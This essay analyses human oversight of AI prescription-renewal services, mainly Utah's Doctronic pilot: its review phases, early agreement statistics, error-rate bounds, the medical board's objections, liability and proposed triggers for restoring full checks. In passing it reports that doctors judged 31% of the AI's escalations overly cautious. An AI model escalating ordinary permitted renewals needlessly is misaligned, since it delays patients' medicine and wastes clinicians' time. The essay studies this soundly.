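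Supporters of SB 903 acknowledged the shortage of mental-health providers but argued that it doesn't make an unsafe substitute safe. EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, which reproduces a release from the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association told lawmakers that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. People with no therapist may also be the least likely to have someone who notices when a chatbot's advice is harmful.

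Both sides have interests at stake, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. TechNet's members sell technology, while SB 903's sponsors included associations of psychologists and therapists and a health workers' union, and Padilla and his supporters openly wanted to prevent AI from displacing professionals. The supporters' argument is strongest for products presented as therapists, because the name encourages people to trust a product that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. It is weaker for routine intake questions, where an error is often easy to correct at the first appointment, unless the screening misses someone in immediate danger.

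SB 903 also contained a possible compromise. According to Holland & Knight, it would have allowed AI to communicate directly with psychotherapy clients if the FDA had cleared the product. The FDA's review of the product would then have replaced a professional's approval of each message. This would help people without a therapist only if companies could obtain clearance, and someone would have to keep checking the product as it changed to protect those people. Padilla has said he will reintroduce the legislation, and Newsom has invited a narrower version.

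## When can a service stop checking every decision?

A service can stop checking every decision of a given type once it has reviewed enough of them to show that serious errors are rare enough to tolerate. This evidence counts only if the reviewers would have noticed such errors. Decisions about blood thinners need a longer record of reviews than decisions about hay-fever tablets because errors can do more harm, so a service should relax its checks for one type of decision at a time.

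Utah has published an unusually detailed plan for relaxing checks. In its pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company, an AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under the plan, a doctor first approves every renewal. In the next stage, renewals are reviewed soon after they are issued, and in the last, a random sample is reviewed. In the summer of 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal.

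### The three phases

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. The patient answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. The AI either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor's review.

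The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases in part 3C of Schedule B. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | When doctors review the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
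| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

Part 3C also requires Doctronic to measure, in phase one, the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. But part 3C sets no pass mark for any of these. The state later wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but it gave no number there either, so an impatient regulator could accept almost any result.

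Two press accounts describe the phases differently from the signed agreement, which is the better authority. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The 10% figure could reflect a later change, though, because the Office's director can amend the plan in writing.

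In July 2026 doctors were still checking every decision, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months after it began. The twelve-month agreement ran to 24 October 2026 and could be extended once. It is not clear whether the state extended it or let the pilot enter phase two.

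### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the queried cases, which brought the share accepted by either reviewer to 97%. Reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

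These percentages are easier to compare when applied to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

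The 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted matter most for the later phases, because in those phases the AI would send them to the pharmacy before any doctor had looked at them. Not all of them would be harmful, since a doctor who wants a recent blood test may find from the result that the renewal was fine.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If the state kept to the agreement, phase one covered at most 250 patients, though some of them renewed several prescriptions. The state has also started an independent evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board. Neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare's article reports any findings from it.

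An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. In that time, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

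The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may never learn that an AI approved the renewal.

### What 250 clean cases would prove

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, a service renewing 100,000 prescriptions a year could still make about 240 serious errors annually.

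Both bounds are somewhat too low. The AI recommends renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 cases include about 180 renewals that could do harm, which raises the first bound to 1.7%, and 1,250 cases include about 900, which raises the second to 0.33%. If reviewers notice only a third of serious errors, as doctors did with faulty message drafts, the bounds triple to 5% and 1%. Checking a renewal is a different task, and Doctronic's reviewers may do much better, but nobody has published a test of how well they do it.

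A fairly unsafe system could also have a clean phase one by luck. The table assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers miss nothing.

| True rate of serious failures | Chance of none in 250 cases | Chance of none in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | almost zero |
| 0.5% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 29% |

An AI that fails seriously in one case in 500 would have a 61% chance of getting through phase one without a serious failure. Phase two would probably expose the problem, but the AI would issue about two seriously wrong renewals to that phase's 1,000 patients. How much harm those do depends on how quickly doctors review them. If a doctor reads the case within an hour, the pharmacy can often cancel the order before the patient collects it, and phase two then protects patients almost as well as phase one. Part 3C sets no deadline for these reviews.

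The evidence is weaker still for individual drugs. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, phase one averages little more than one patient per drug, and most of those patients will be renewing common drugs. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not appearing in phase one. The AI could then enter phase two with a perfect record without ever having renewed that drug.

In phase three, a fault in the AI's decisions would affect an average of 10 to 20 people before one of them appeared in a 5–10% sample. Because the review is monthly, some patients would finish a 30-day supply before a doctor looked at their case. This is tolerable for a skin cream, but the service should keep reviewing every blood thinner renewal on the day it is issued, whatever the overall error rate.

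### Whether agreement measures safety

When serious harm is rare, regulators need a measure they can use before enough cases accumulate, and doctors' agreement with the AI is the obvious candidate because it is quick and cheap to measure. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious drug-related event within three months, there would be about one such event in the first two phases combined, too few to show whether the AI was safer or more dangerous than an ordinary renewal.

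But the 97% figure overstates doctors' agreement with the AI, because the pilot's second reviewers looked only at renewals that the first reviewer had queried. They could turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. If a second doctor had also queried 9% of the renewals that the first accepted, both would have accepted only about 83%. The 91% figure better reflects how often one doctor accepts the AI's recommendations.

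According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is a good reason not to consider 91% too low, since no system can agree consistently with doctors who disagree among themselves. But agreement doesn't show that the doctors are right. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a hospital stopped a drug last week and the patient forgot to mention it, the doctor and the AI may both approve the renewal and count as agreeing.

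Agreement also gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time and delays the patient's medicine, while a wrongly renewed drug can put the patient in hospital. If a service escalated less, agreement and the number of dangerous renewals could both rise.

A stronger test would give some reviewers the patient's full chart and hide the AI's recommendation until they had made their own. The service could also send in simulated patients with a known reason for refusal, such as black stools while taking a blood thinner, which can signal internal bleeding. With enough of these cases, the service would learn how often the AI and the reviewers each miss a danger, without waiting for a real patient to be harmed.

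### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

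The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that doctors were approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks were not met. It invited the Board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The two have since formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

The state's argument depends on a doctor approving each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so it was sound for phase one but won't justify phase two. The Board's complaint about consultation was also reasonable, since its members are among the people best placed to say which drugs need closer checking.

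Their larger point is that the AI has limited information. A Surescripts record shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic can't.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that long-term records are most useful in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's chart or arrange a free telehealth appointment before renewing. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these options and record their reasons if they decline.

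Its main argument is that ordinary renewals are often poorly informed too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. A strict requirement would also exclude many people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot could help most. By one estimate the Office cites, about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

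Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is fair, since many patients never receive the ideal care that critics use as the standard. But some medicines on the drug list evidently do need the chart, although the Office argues that charts matter less here because the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memorandum, the Office asks for current laboratory results before Doctronic renews two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It also asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

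For the three anti-clotting drugs, the Office also proposed asking about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and referring any "yes" to a doctor. A doctor would see patients at about day 90 and review them twice a year after that. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids on its own. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, would come off the list. The state's slides show that it removed one drug, while The Insider reports that it removed several, including a drug for arrhythmia.

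These changes are probably the best result of the dispute so far. They base the level of checking on how dangerous the drug is rather than how many patients the pilot has served.

### Liability and gradual widening

In a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*, Stanford University health law professor Michelle Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Ordinarily, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether a company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

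The agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Becker's Hospital Review reported a price of $4 per renewal, so the cap would have been $200 for almost every patient. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and the state's slides include updated terms among the changes to the pilot.

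Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but this helps a patient only if someone can establish that the company is liable. The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handles. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it removes one of the usual incentives for care. As doctors check fewer decisions, it becomes more important that the company is clearly liable.

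Mello's second concern is "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders have described plans of this kind. Reviewers found some of the system's escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

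Adding a drug or retuning the AI to be less cautious would weaken the evidence from phase one. Doctors' 91% agreement rate applies to renewals that a cautious AI recommended. A less cautious version would also recommend borderline cases, where it is most likely to be wrong. The state has told TechTarget's readers, through its data sheet, that it is not rushing to reduce this caution. The agreement also requires written approval for changes to the plan and limits the AI to listed drugs, but part 3C doesn't require a new drug or a retuned AI to go back to phase one.

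### The newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, with 12-month agreements. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how clinicians will supervise them.

August AI's pilot is the most similar to Doctronic's. It will renew prescriptions for stable adults. At first, clinicians will review each renewal before release, and in later phases they will review it only afterwards. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports an initial list of about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. The state has added outside evaluators, better access to health records, clearer accountability for the company and a formula for rating each drug's risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These additions answer several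 criticisms of the Doctronic pilot.

Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase. Unlike the two renewal services, Nolla Health's AI will issue first-time prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. In Nolla's first phase, two physicians will review every prescription before release. In the second phase, physicians will review every prescription after release, and in the last phase they will review at least 10%.

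Nolla also has pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. To advance, its AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning cases where a patient doesn't qualify for the drug and needs a physician. Doctronic's AI would miss the 95% mark if only the first reviewer's opinion counted (91%), but meet it if a match with either reviewer were enough (97%). An agreement that sets a pass mark therefore also needs to specify whose opinion counts.

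The hard-stop rule is the more useful of the two because it targets dangerous mistakes. How well it tests the AI depends on how many patients with a hard stop are included. If there were ten and the AI stopped them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four. Acne patients with a hard stop may be uncommon, so Nolla would need simulated ones to make the test demanding.

### When to reduce checks and when to restore them

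A service can set its own pass mark for each type of decision, based on the harm an error could cause. Suppose it will tolerate a serious error in 1% of hay-fever renewals but only 0.1% of blood-thinner renewals. If its reviewers catch every error, it needs about 300 reviews with no serious errors for the first group and 3,000 for the second. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch only half, it needs twice as many. A small service may never see 3,000 blood-thinner renewals. If so, it should keep checking them all.

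Relaxing the checks can save doctors a lot of work even if the riskiest drugs stay under full review. At Doctronic's current rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors in phase three would handle the 280 escalations and review 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals, roughly a third of the cases they see now. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal would add to that number, but most of the saving would remain.

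The service should also decide in advance what would make it return to checking every decision. Utah can demand a plan from Doctronic or end the pilot at any time, but a regulator with only these general powers has to argue each case while patients are exposed to risk. The triggers below are suggestions, not Utah's rules.

| Event | What doctors approve before release again |
|---|---|
| A new AI model, new instructions or a lower threshold for approval | All renewals, until the new version has its own clean record |
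| A new drug or a new group of patients | Renewals for that drug or group |
| One error that could have killed someone | All renewals that could share its cause |
| Two serious errors in one month's sample | All renewals, until staff find the cause |

When a new version is introduced, the service can return to full checking for a shorter time if it first runs the new version on past cases and has doctors examine every decision that changed. Small software fixes that can't affect a decision don't need this review, but someone other than the developer should confirm that they can't.

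The last trigger requires at least two serious errors in a month's sample, because a rule that reacted to every error would keep the service permanently in phase one. Suppose the service issues 1,000 renewals a month and doctors review a random 100. If 0.2% of renewals contain a serious error, the sample will include two or more about once in 57 months, so false alarms are rare. If the rate jumps to 2%, the trigger has about a 60% chance of being met each month. Until it is met, about 20 patients a month would receive a faulty renewal, so the service also needs reports from pharmacists and patients.

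Restoring full checks also requires doctors who are free to do them. A service that cut its medical staff after reaching phase three would have to find roughly three times as many hours of review at short notice. If it couldn't, it would have to stop renewing prescriptions, and some patients would run out of medicine. Utah allows a pharmacist to dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A service could arrange in advance for patients to use this while its doctors catch up.
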